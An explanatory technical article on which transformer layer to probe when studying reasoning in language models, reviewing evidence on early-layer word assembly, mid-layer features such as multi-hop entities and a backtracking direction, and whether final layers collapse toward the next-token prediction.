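# Which transformer layer to probe for reasoning: early, middle and late layers, and whether the final layers collapse toward the output

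## What does it mean to probe a layer, and why does a layer have to be chosen?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the text, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers who study how a model reasons often examine these numbers directly, because the text a model writes may not fully reflect the computation that produced it. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers from one layer and predicts a property such as whether the step the model has just written is correct. Models have dozens of layers, so researchers have to choose which one to probe. Studies of reasoning often choose a layer near the middle and justify the choice in a few sentences.

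### One token's path through the model

Suppose a model solving a word problem has just written "Three boxes of 12 make 36 eggs." The software splits this text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This example follows the last token, the full stop.

The model looks the full stop up in a table and retrieves a vector, its embedding. The Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is of a typical size: the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer (or block) makes two additions to it. The attention part gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and adds the result. The feed-forward part then works on the updated vector at that position alone and adds a result of its own. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric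 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ is the embedding. Much of the interpretability literature, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), calls this running vector the residual stream. Unrolling the equation, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) does, shows that the state after any layer equals the embedding plus every update so far. That doesn't guarantee that early contributions survive, since a later update can cancel an earlier one.

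After the last layer $L$ the model rescales the vector to a standard size (the final normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process at the new position. A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds. In these "decoder-only" models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at our full stop can depend only on the text up to and including the full stop.

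### Training and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. Their probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

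where $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is an offset.

In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096, and a probe for "this step is correct" has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If the state at the full stop is $(1.0, 0.3)$, the score is $2.0 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 1.2$, which gives a probability of 0.77 that the step is correct. A step with the state $(0.2, 0.9)$ scores $-1.0$, which gives a probability of 0.27.

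To find good values for $w$ and $b$, a researcher collects many written steps, labels each as correct or incorrect, and records the hidden state at the last token of each. A fitting program then lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average over the steps of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label. If the first toy step is correct, its cross-entropy is 0.26. If the second is also correct, its cross-entropy is 1.31, and the program shifts the probe's weights to reduce that. The language model's own weights do not change.

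A probe should be judged on steps it did not train on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) splits its data by question, because states from the same chain resemble one another and a probe could score higher just from having trained on other steps in that chain. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy would be misleading because in one of the paper's two models only 17% of states carry the positive label, so a probe that always answered no would be right 83% of the time.

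Each hidden state's label comes from an unusual test. The state is copied from a chain of thought into a second run of the same question, in which the model has to answer immediately, and is labeled positive if that run gives the right answer. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to the egg example. They split long chains of thought into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, had another model mark those answers right or wrong, and probed the state at each chunk's last token. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K (school word problems), 0.84 on the harder MATH set and 0.67 on logic puzzles. They allowed the probe to be a small nonlinear network, but their search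 over probe sizes often selected a linear one.

### A layer and a position

The hidden states for one answer form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A study has to choose which layer and which tokens to read, and the choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. Probes for false statements commonly read the last generated token, although *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that the tokens spelling out the answer work substantially better. It uses the end of the first sentence as a substitute that takes little computation to find. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt. For chains of thought, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, use the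 last token of each sentence because they found that averaging over the whole sentence separated the patterns they were looking for less well.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a probe's accuracy changes with position alone. Their probe peaked at 79% accuracy. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the probe read a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at 95% of the way through. A finding that one layer beats another therefore holds, strictly, only for the position where they were compared.

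Storage is one reason not to keep every layer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) puts the states of a 32-layer model over 96 tokens at about 25 megabytes per example. At the same rate, a chain of thought of 8,000 tokens would take roughly two gigabytes. But a study that needs only the end of each step can discard the states at most tokens, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer in that way. Running a trained linear probe takes only one dot product, which took under half a millisecond in the system of *Grounding Probes* (2026).

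The steps after reading a layer usually take the most compute. Mehrafarin and Konstas have to rerun the model for every state they label, so they kept only three late layers. They also wanted to change the model's behaviour, and they made the change at the layer where they had taken the labels. Using a single layer also simplifies reporting and keeps comparisons matched. For that reason, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) fix layer 20 for most of their analysis in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, which measures how widely each token's attention spreads. They state that they do not claim it is the best layer.

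### Information that is present and information a probe can extract

A probe's score at a layer and the amount of information the layer holds can move in opposite directions, so the score is not a reliable measure of that information.

Let $X$ be the input text and $H_\ell$ the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$. The model computes $H_\ell$ from $H_{\ell-1}$ and nothing else, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applies:

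$$I(X; H_\ell) \le I(X; H_{\ell-1})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Taken over all positions, a later layer can never hold more information about the text than an earlier one. Yet Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes on an image network, ResNet-50, fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. They explain the apparent conflict by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

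The vector at a single position, however, can gain information from layer to layer. Before the first layer, the vector at our full stop is just the embedding of a full stop. In Llama and Qwen models, this embedding does not include the token's place in the text, so it is the same after a correct sum as after a wrong one, and no probe of any size could tell the two apart. Attention has to move information about the sum from earlier positions to the full stop, and a probe that reads only the full stop benefits from each layer that does so.

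In one sense, the state at the last position contains all the information in the prompt from almost the first layer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last position. They also compared 100,000 real prompts in pairs and found no two that shared a state at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the end. Since the state at the full stop identifies the text so far, and the text determines whether the sum is right, a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from practically any layer. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

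A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can separate. Suppose a step is correct exactly when two numbers in the hidden state have the same sign, with all four sign combinations equally common and equally spread. The hidden state then fully determines whether the step is correct, but no weighted sum of the two numbers separates correct steps from incorrect ones. A multilayer probe could separate them easily, but *Grounding Probes* points out that such a probe can compute the target itself, which makes it hard to tell what the model had computed from what the probe added. Most researchers accept the limits of a linear probe for that reason. Even when a linear probe finds information, this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

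Alain and Bengio probed the ResNet for the same labels it was trained to predict, so training pushed the network to make those labels separable at the output. A language model's training does the same for the next token, but whether a reasoning step is correct may become easier to read with depth, or harder, or easier and then harder. The ResNet result is therefore not a reason to go straight to the last layer of a language model.

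### Which layer is layer 31?

The same layer number can refer to different layers, depending on how they are counted. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used *Transformers* library describes the hidden states it returns as the output of each layer plus, optionally, the initial embedding. With the embedding included, a 32-layer model returns 33 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding, as the code description in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) explains. Entry 31 is therefore the output of the second-to-last block. But programmers also number the blocks themselves from 0, which makes block 31 the last one. A paper that reports "layer 31" without further detail could mean either.

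Harrasse and colleagues, for example, use layers 31, 47 and 27 as the "final" layers of models with 32, 48 and 28 blocks. Mehrafarin and Konstas include a layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B in their late band. If that is the last block, a state copied in there can influence only the very next token, because no later attention ever reads it. With one more block to go, it can influence every token that follows. (Their main results come from layer 29, where the question doesn't arise.)

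The last hidden state that the software returns may already have gone through the final normalisation, while the others have not. A plot of vector length or spread against depth can then jump at its last point because of the normalisation rather than the last layer. In the middle of the network, an error of one layer rarely matters much, and relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers) is precise enough to compare models of different sizes. At the very end, however, an error of one layer may determine whether the representations appear to collapse.

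### The usual argument for the middle

Harrasse and colleagues make the plainest case for probing a middle layer. They exclude early layers because representations specific to reasoning have not yet formed there. They exclude late layers because the output distribution dominates them, so that states "tend to collapse into a small number of token prediction modes". At a middle layer, the model has begun structuring its reasoning but has not yet committed to a particular output. Li and colleagues make a milder case that doesn't mention collapse. They say that early layers retain more local regularities of wording, grammar and position, middle layers are more likely to keep track of the state of the task, and later layers can specialise in output format and the expression of the answer.

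The architecture makes the argument somewhat plausible, because an early state is an embedding with few additions and the last block's output is used only to produce the next token. But these facts don't establish how soon the useful additions arrive or how many layers before the last one the preparation for output begins. Ruling out both ends also leaves many layers to choose from. The "middle" layers that Harrasse and colleagues choose are 22 of 32, 28 of 48 and 20 of 28, at relative depths of 0.69, 0.58 and 0.71, all past halfway.

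Zhang and colleagues read correctness from the last layer, despite the argument against using it, and reached the AUROC of 0.84 on MATH. The last layer was plainly useful, but they compared no other layers, so a middle one might have done better.

Several predictions follow from this argument, and each can fail separately. In early layers, linear probes for properties of reasoning should do badly, and worse than probes for wording or grammar. Final-layer states should cluster by next token, and this clustering should blur distinctions between reasoning steps that were easy to read in earlier layers. In the layers between, probe scores should peak for reasoning in particular, because a peak for every property would be weak evidence of where reasoning happens.

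## Why are early layers usually passed over?

If reasoning features have not yet formed in early layers, those layers must be doing something else. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, give the best-known account of what that is. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia language models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. Most of these changes did limited damage and left 72% to 95% of the original accuracy, but removing the first layer ruined the predictions. From this and other measurements they proposed four "stages of inference":

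- Detokenization, in the first layers, joins word pieces and neighbouring words into units such as a whole word or a full name.
- Feature engineering, up to about halfway, builds features of meaning from the context.
- Prediction ensembling, from about halfway, turns those features into candidate next tokens.
- Residual sharpening, in the last few layers, suppresses features and tokens that would add noise to the prediction.

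Attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that their averages may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. The models they studied had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) still call the account a hypothesis in the later published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

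In this account, probe accuracy rises most during the feature engineering stage, which starts well before the middle of the network. The probing and steering results it cites as evidence are about places, dates, sentiment and truth, not steps of reasoning. The account doesn't claim that early layers lack reasoning features.

### How many layers does it take to assemble a word?

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that a model normally receives as one token and fed them in as pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", or "err" and "or" for "error". Llama 2 7B reconstructed "poor" well, meaning that its late hidden state closely matched the one for the intact word, but it reconstructed "error" badly. They then copied the output of one attention component from the "poor" run into the "error" run, at the shared last piece "or". Over thousands of such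 pairs, copying from the second layer moved the final state 53% of the way towards the well-reconstructed word, the largest effect of any single component in this test.

The process took until about layer 6 for words split into six pieces. Across twelve models, it occurred mostly within the first 6% to 30% of layers. It took only one to five layers for two-piece words in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses.

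Wider context takes more layers to reach a token. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on isolated words to predict whether the model would reconstruct them. At layer 2, the probe worked almost as well on words inside real sentences (an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.94), but in deeper layers it did much worse on them. Their explanation is that little of the sentence has reached the word by layer 2, so its state still resembles that of the isolated word. A single-token probe for whether a step is correct should therefore perform poorly in these first layers.

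This is a good reason to skip the first five or six layers of a 32-layer model, but not layer 10.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) analyses the predictions forming inside the model and finds that fact recall and reasoning use later layers, while early layers favour frequent tokens as statistical guesses made with too little context. But it leaves chains of thought to future work. Progress towards the next token is also a poor measure of whether a feature exists, because, according to Lad and colleagues, the model builds most of its features while making very little progress towards a prediction.

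### When do probes first beat chance?

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the layer at which a probe starts to work on factual questions and on mathematics problems. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers labeled a question "inconsistent" if its answers varied in meaning more than was typical for that model and question set, whether or not the answers were correct. A linear probe predicted this label from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

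Their pre-registered test probed the model at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth. They defined the onset as the first depth where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65. On average, the onset for reasoning came 13.64 percentage points of depth later than for factual questions (95% interval 2.27 to 27.27). This met their preset criterion, but they judged the result fragile. The onsets took only three different values, a permutation test gave p = 0.052, and the gap shrank to about 6 points without two late GSM8K results.

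Ghosh and colleagues then repeated the probing at 21 depths and required the probe to pass the threshold at two consecutive depths. The mean onset was 6.8% of depth for factual questions and 28.1% for reasoning, a gap of 21.26 points (interval 9.72 to 33.05, p = 0.004). This finer test found a gap in the same direction as the first test, but larger. They designed it after seeing the first result and ran it on the same generated answers, so it does not independently confirm that result.

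The results also differ a lot between question sets:

| Questions | Onsets (% of depth) | Best AUROC at any depth | Probe beat a word-based baseline at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5 (nine results), 15 (two results) | 0.78–0.94 | 2 of 11 |
| GSM8K word problems | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.68–0.75 | 4 of 4 |
| MATH, levels 1–2 | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.73–0.88 | 3 of 5 |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.80–0.88 | 2 of 4 |

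The hardest mathematics problems have early onsets, which fits poorly with the idea that reasoning features take longer to form. Ghosh and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for this. Without GSM8K, the gap falls to 12.6 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero (1.3 to 25.8).

The baseline in the last column is a classifier whose only input is which words the question contains. It did at least as well as the probe in nine of the eleven factual results, so the early onsets there may reflect the question's wording rather than recall of facts. On GSM8K the probe beat the baseline in all four models, which is the study's best evidence for a late signal that depends on more than wording.

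Even there, the fixed threshold makes the onset harder to interpret. The GSM8K probes are the weakest in the table, and a weak signal crosses 0.65 late even if it starts to grow early. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K probe never got above 0.676, so its onset at 60% of depth reflects the signal's strength almost as much as where the signal begins.

### A score for every layer

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of scores for each of 32 layers. These must come from the distilled Llama 8B reasoning model, the only one of the paper's seven models with 32 layers. The table doesn't name its task, but the scores are consistent with the paper's task of predicting harmful responses and are far above those of its mathematics probes, which reached at most 0.76. The table is therefore evidence about an abstract property in a reasoning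 model, but probably not about reasoning itself.

With prompt and response pooled over tokens, the AUROC was:

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Layer 13 scored best, though without pooling it tied with layer 11. But the differences are tiny, and most of the rise happens by layer 8, a quarter of the way up. Average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when positive cases are rare, kept improving for longer, from 0.62 at layer 8 to 0.72 at layer 13. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used every second layer from layer 9 upwards for their own multi-layer probe of this model.

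These probes are small nonlinear networks that can draw on every token, so their weak scores at layers 0 to 2 are harder to explain by the limits of a linear probe or by reading the wrong position. The model had probably not yet computed much of what the probe needed. But if the task is indeed detecting harmfulness, weak early scores are not specific to reasoning. Probes for any property that depends on the meaning of a whole passage may score poorly at first and improve quickly in later layers.

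### Features that are present but hard to find

A probe may also perform poorly on an early layer because the feature is encoded nonlinearly or at another token. Work on two-hop questions shows how much the choice of token matters.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer by reasoning, a model must first work out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions. The researchers copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state encodes, a technique called Patchscopes. They did the same with the state at the last token, and recorded the first layer at which the description named the intermediate entity. These are the averages for questions that the models answered correctly:

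| Model | Layers in model | Found at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | Found at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 |

Reading only the last token would date the first hop five or six layers too late in the 32-layer models. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem, and many tasks then peak in early layers. Early information can also be missed because of its form. When Biran and colleagues read the early states through the model's own output vocabulary, the entity was not among the top tokens, although Patchscopes could recover it. They did not train a linear probe, which might have found it.

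The timing also seems to affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity appeared three layers later in questions that the model got wrong than in those it got right. Biran and colleagues then copied later states back into earlier layers, so that the model had more layers left to process them. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

Patchscopes may make features seem to appear in earlier layers than they do, because the model keeps processing the copied state and could complete the lookup during the readout. It also found the entity in only 46% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Still, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order using token probabilities rather than Patchscopes. By layer 5, its model gives the intermediate entity a high probability at the first relation in the question, and the final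 answer's probability starts to rise at the second relation only after that.

This order does not hold for longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, also used Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B and also found the intermediate entity of two-hop questions early, on average at layer 4.6 at the subject and layer 11.8 at the last token. But in four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity appeared at the subject (layer 5.6), which could not happen if the model worked strictly hop by hop. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. If so, finding an answer in an early layer does not show that the model reached it by reasoning.

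### A backtracking direction at layer 10

Recalling who performed a song takes only a little reasoning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, which is closer to what researchers look for in chains of thought. A model backtracks when it abandons a line of work and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

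Researchers ran the base model Llama 3.1 8B over text written by a reasoning model that had been trained from it. They averaged the base model's hidden states at tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting direction to the reasoning model's states made it backtrack much more often. They tried directions from all 32 layers, and those from around layer 10 worked best. The same direction never made the base model backtrack, so training the reasoning model seems to have given an existing feature a new use.

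The layer-10 direction does more than raise the scores of words like "Wait", since directions from later layers raise those scores more but steer the model less well. Something that matters for backtracking is therefore available about a third of the way up the model, at less than half the relative depth of the layer Harrasse and colleagues chose, which was layer 22 of 32.

Steering results don't show that layer 10 is the best layer to probe. A change at layer 10 has more layers left in which to take effect than a change near the top, so late directions could steer badly and still be easy to read. The layer-10 direction did poorly as a probe because it was present through much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model.

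### How well supported is "not yet formed"?

There is good support for passing over roughly the first tenth of a model's layers. The model is still joining word pieces there, little context has reached each token, and even a flexible probe that can draw on all tokens does poorly. Probes for the type of reasoning step also perform near chance in the earliest layers.

Between the first few layers and about a third of the way up the model, "not yet formed" is too strong, because intermediate entities and a direction that triggers backtracking both appear in that range. The main evidence for the opposite view is four GSM8K results from one model family, with a weak signal and a label that measures consistency. A researcher can skip the first few layers with little risk, but skipping layers 8 to 12 of a 32-layer model needs evidence from the task being studied, at more than one token position.

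## Do the final layers really collapse toward the next token?

The case against probing late layers starts from the training objective. A language model learns by lowering the cross-entropy of the next token, and the last layer's output is used only for that prediction. Hidden states in earlier layers also provide information to later positions through attention. Training therefore doesn't directly reward keeping information in the last layer's output unless it helps predict the next token.

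Two different reasoning steps, such as a subtraction and a check of an earlier result, can both have "the" as the next token. They then need similar logits, at least for the likely tokens, and similar hidden states are an easy way to produce them. Harrasse and colleagues apply this idea to all reasoning steps and expect late states to fall into a few prediction modes.

### How far can two states differ and still predict "the"?

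Write $u$ for the normalised last hidden state and $w_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$. The logit of $t$ is $w_t \cdot u$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits count:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot u$$

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.80, "So" 0.15 and "Wait" 0.05 after a correct step, and "the" 0.80, "So" 0.05 and "Wait" 0.15 after a wrong step. The top token and its probability are the same in both cases, but the logit of "Wait" minus the logit of "So" is −1.10 after the correct step and +1.10 after the wrong one. A linear probe on $u$ with the weights $w_{\text{Wait}} - w_{\text{So}}$ would therefore separate the two steps.

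Nearly all differences between normalised states change the prediction at least slightly. In GPT-2, the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. Its singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the hidden state by how strongly they affect the logits. A change of length 1 along direction $i$ moves the logits by a distance $\sigma_i$, the singular value. If no $\sigma_i$ is zero, and no direction raises all logits equally, different normalised states always give different distributions, and the exact probabilities are enough to reconstruct the state.

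The argument for collapse therefore holds in one extreme case. If the correct next-token probabilities at two steps were identical for all 50,257 tokens, a perfect model would have to give both steps the same normalised state. Sharing only the most likely next token is a much weaker condition.

Small differences in the state can also matter more than they seem to. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final state's component along them with its average. In all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did. Yet it changed the predicted probabilities several times more on average.

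This happens because the leading candidates for the next token, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ along these directions, while most of the vocabulary does not. The effect is uneven, since the changes beat random ones in only 47% to 68% of documents. But dismissing these directions as noise would sometimes discard information that decides between the top two tokens.

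A few directions do have almost no direct effect on the logits, though a probe can read them as easily as any others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen such directions. Some neurons write almost entirely into them. This lengthens the vector, so the final normalisation scales everything else down and the prediction becomes less confident. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found evidence of the same mechanism. Removing some features in this near-null space changed how uncertain the prediction was, and the change was smaller when the normalisation's scale was held fixed.

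On this account, a property of a reasoning step should survive to the last layer if it affects the distribution of the next token. Correctness may well affect it, because a model that has just made a mistake is probably more likely to write "Wait". This reason doesn't apply to a property that matters only twenty tokens later, but such a property may still survive, because removing it would require an update that cancels it.

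### The logit lens and what it misses

Much of the picture of late layers as output machinery comes from a simple tool. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the final readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens decodes a layer's hidden state into the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. It is unreliable in some models, so Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. The tuned lens applies a linear map and an offset to the state before decoding it, and they fit both separately for each layer.

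A researcher can use either lens to track how a prediction develops from layer to layer, but not to show that the state has lost its other information, because a lens returns a next-token distribution whatever else the state contains.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested a part of the hidden state that the logit lens barely detects. They took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and shuffled the states' components along them between token positions in layers 20 to 23. The models then had to answer from a passage that contradicted a well-known fact. Qwen3 8B preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time before the shuffle and 22% after it. Shuffling components along other directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, lowered the rate only to 81%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first shuffle caused a smaller drop,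 from 83% to 65%.

Questions that the models answered from memory, with no passage, were almost unaffected. So at these intermediate layers the models use information about the context that a token readout hardly shows. The experiment doesn't show how much of that information reaches the last layer.

### Four things that researchers call collapse

Disagreements about late layers are partly disagreements about the word. Researchers use it for at least four different findings:

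| Name used here | What happens | What it would mean for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Within-token collapse | States that precede the same next token become nearly identical | It could not separate two steps that continue with the same token |
| Loss of rank | States spread over fewer directions | It has fewer strong signals to use, but weak ones may be enough |
| Probe decline | A probe does worse than it did a few layers earlier | The property is harder to read in that form |
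| Clustering | States gather into a few tight groups | It could read only what differs between groups |

Any of these can happen without the others. If all the states that precede a given token shrank to a single point, 10,000 different tokens would still give 10,000 points, which could vary along hundreds of directions. A probe's accuracy can also fall because the property is now encoded nonlinearly, while the spread of the states stays the same.

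Within-token collapse has a counterpart in image classifiers called neural collapse. Late in training, the classifier's states for all images in a class converge toward their average, and the class averages become equal in length, with equal angles between them. For a language model, the natural classes are the possible next tokens.

Clustering most closely matches what Harrasse and colleagues describe, while within-token collapse would be the most damaging for someone studying reasoning. Loss of rank is the easiest to compute and also the easiest to misread.

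### A low rank with three useful directions left

Collect the hidden states of many reasoning steps as the rows of a matrix, and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ now be the singular values of that matrix. Divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The effective rank is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 50 if the states spread equally over 50 directions, and 1 if they all lie along one line through the origin.

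Matrix-based entropy is a close relative that uses squared singular values. In its simplest form, with $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, it is

$$S = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

Squaring gives the largest directions still more weight. Both measures describe how evenly the states fill the space, and neither uses any label.

Suppose the singular-value shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large direction contributes 0.030 to the entropy and the small ones contribute 0.046 each, for a total of 0.168, so the effective rank is $e^{0.168} \approx 1.18$. The matrix-based entropy is 0.003, which corresponds to 1.003 directions. By either measure, these states have nearly collapsed onto a line.

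A probe might not notice. Say that along one of the small directions correct steps sit at +0.01 and wrong steps at −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.001 around each. The two groups are then 20 standard deviations apart, and a probe needs only a large weight on that direction to tell them apart. The other two small directions could separate two further properties. (A probe whose training penalises large weights could miss all three, so it helps to rescale the states first.)

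The large direction might carry no information about the steps. Hidden states often share a big common component, and if that accounts for the 0.97, subtracting the average state leaves three equal shares and an effective rank of 3. A curve of effective rank across layers can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher subtracted the average.

### How much does the next token explain?

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measures within-token collapse in 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao ran the models on Wikipedia articles and recorded the hidden state one layer before the last at each position. Abrahao then grouped these states by the token that came next in the article, kept tokens with at least 50 occurrences, and sorted those tokens into ten broad categories by clustering their average states.

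The total variance of the states splits exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_c n_c \sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - m_{k(c)} \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k \lVert m_k - \mu \rVert^2$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of states that precede token $c$, $\sigma_c^2$ is their variance, and $\mu_c$ is their average. $N_k$ and $m_k$ are the number and average of the states in category $k$, and $\mu$ is the average of all states. The first sum measures the spread among states with the same next token, the second measures the differences between tokens in the same category, and the third measures the differences between categories. If the states had fully collapsed onto the next token, the first sum would be zero.

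| Model | Same next token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance lies among states with the same next token, and only 4% to 12% lies between categories. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose measurements Abrahao regards as degenerate because its class averages lie almost along one line. In Qwen2.5 3B, a state's typical distance from the average for its next token is only about 8% shorter than its typical distance from the overall centre. The shares hardly changed when Abrahao repeated the analysis with around 25,000 token types instead of about 500.

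This is strong evidence against complete within-token collapse in these models, but Abrahao groups the states by the token that actually came next in the article, which may not be the one the model predicted. Two states could both precede "the" even though the model strongly expected "the" in one case and "a" in the other. Some of the 79% to 91% must therefore come from differences in prediction, and grouping by the model's own predictions would give a lower figure. The share of variance also doesn't identify the source of the variance, which could be the topic of the article or a few dimensions with very large values.

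Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Consider a category of just two tokens, "cup" and "glass", and let $q$ be the model's probability for "cup" given that it will be one of the two. The variance of the difference between their logits must be at least

$$16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)\,I$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ and $I$ measures how much the context tells the model about the choice. If $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, $I$ is 0.37 and the minimum is 1.47. The actual variance is 4.83. A model that uses context to choose between "cup" and "glass" therefore can't give both contexts the same final state, even though both words name a drinking vessel.

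The bound held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested, and the typical variance was 21 times the minimum. The proof covers only categories with two tokens. It also guarantees only the variance needed to predict the next token, so it rules out a collapse into broad types of token, but information irrelevant to the next token could still be lost.

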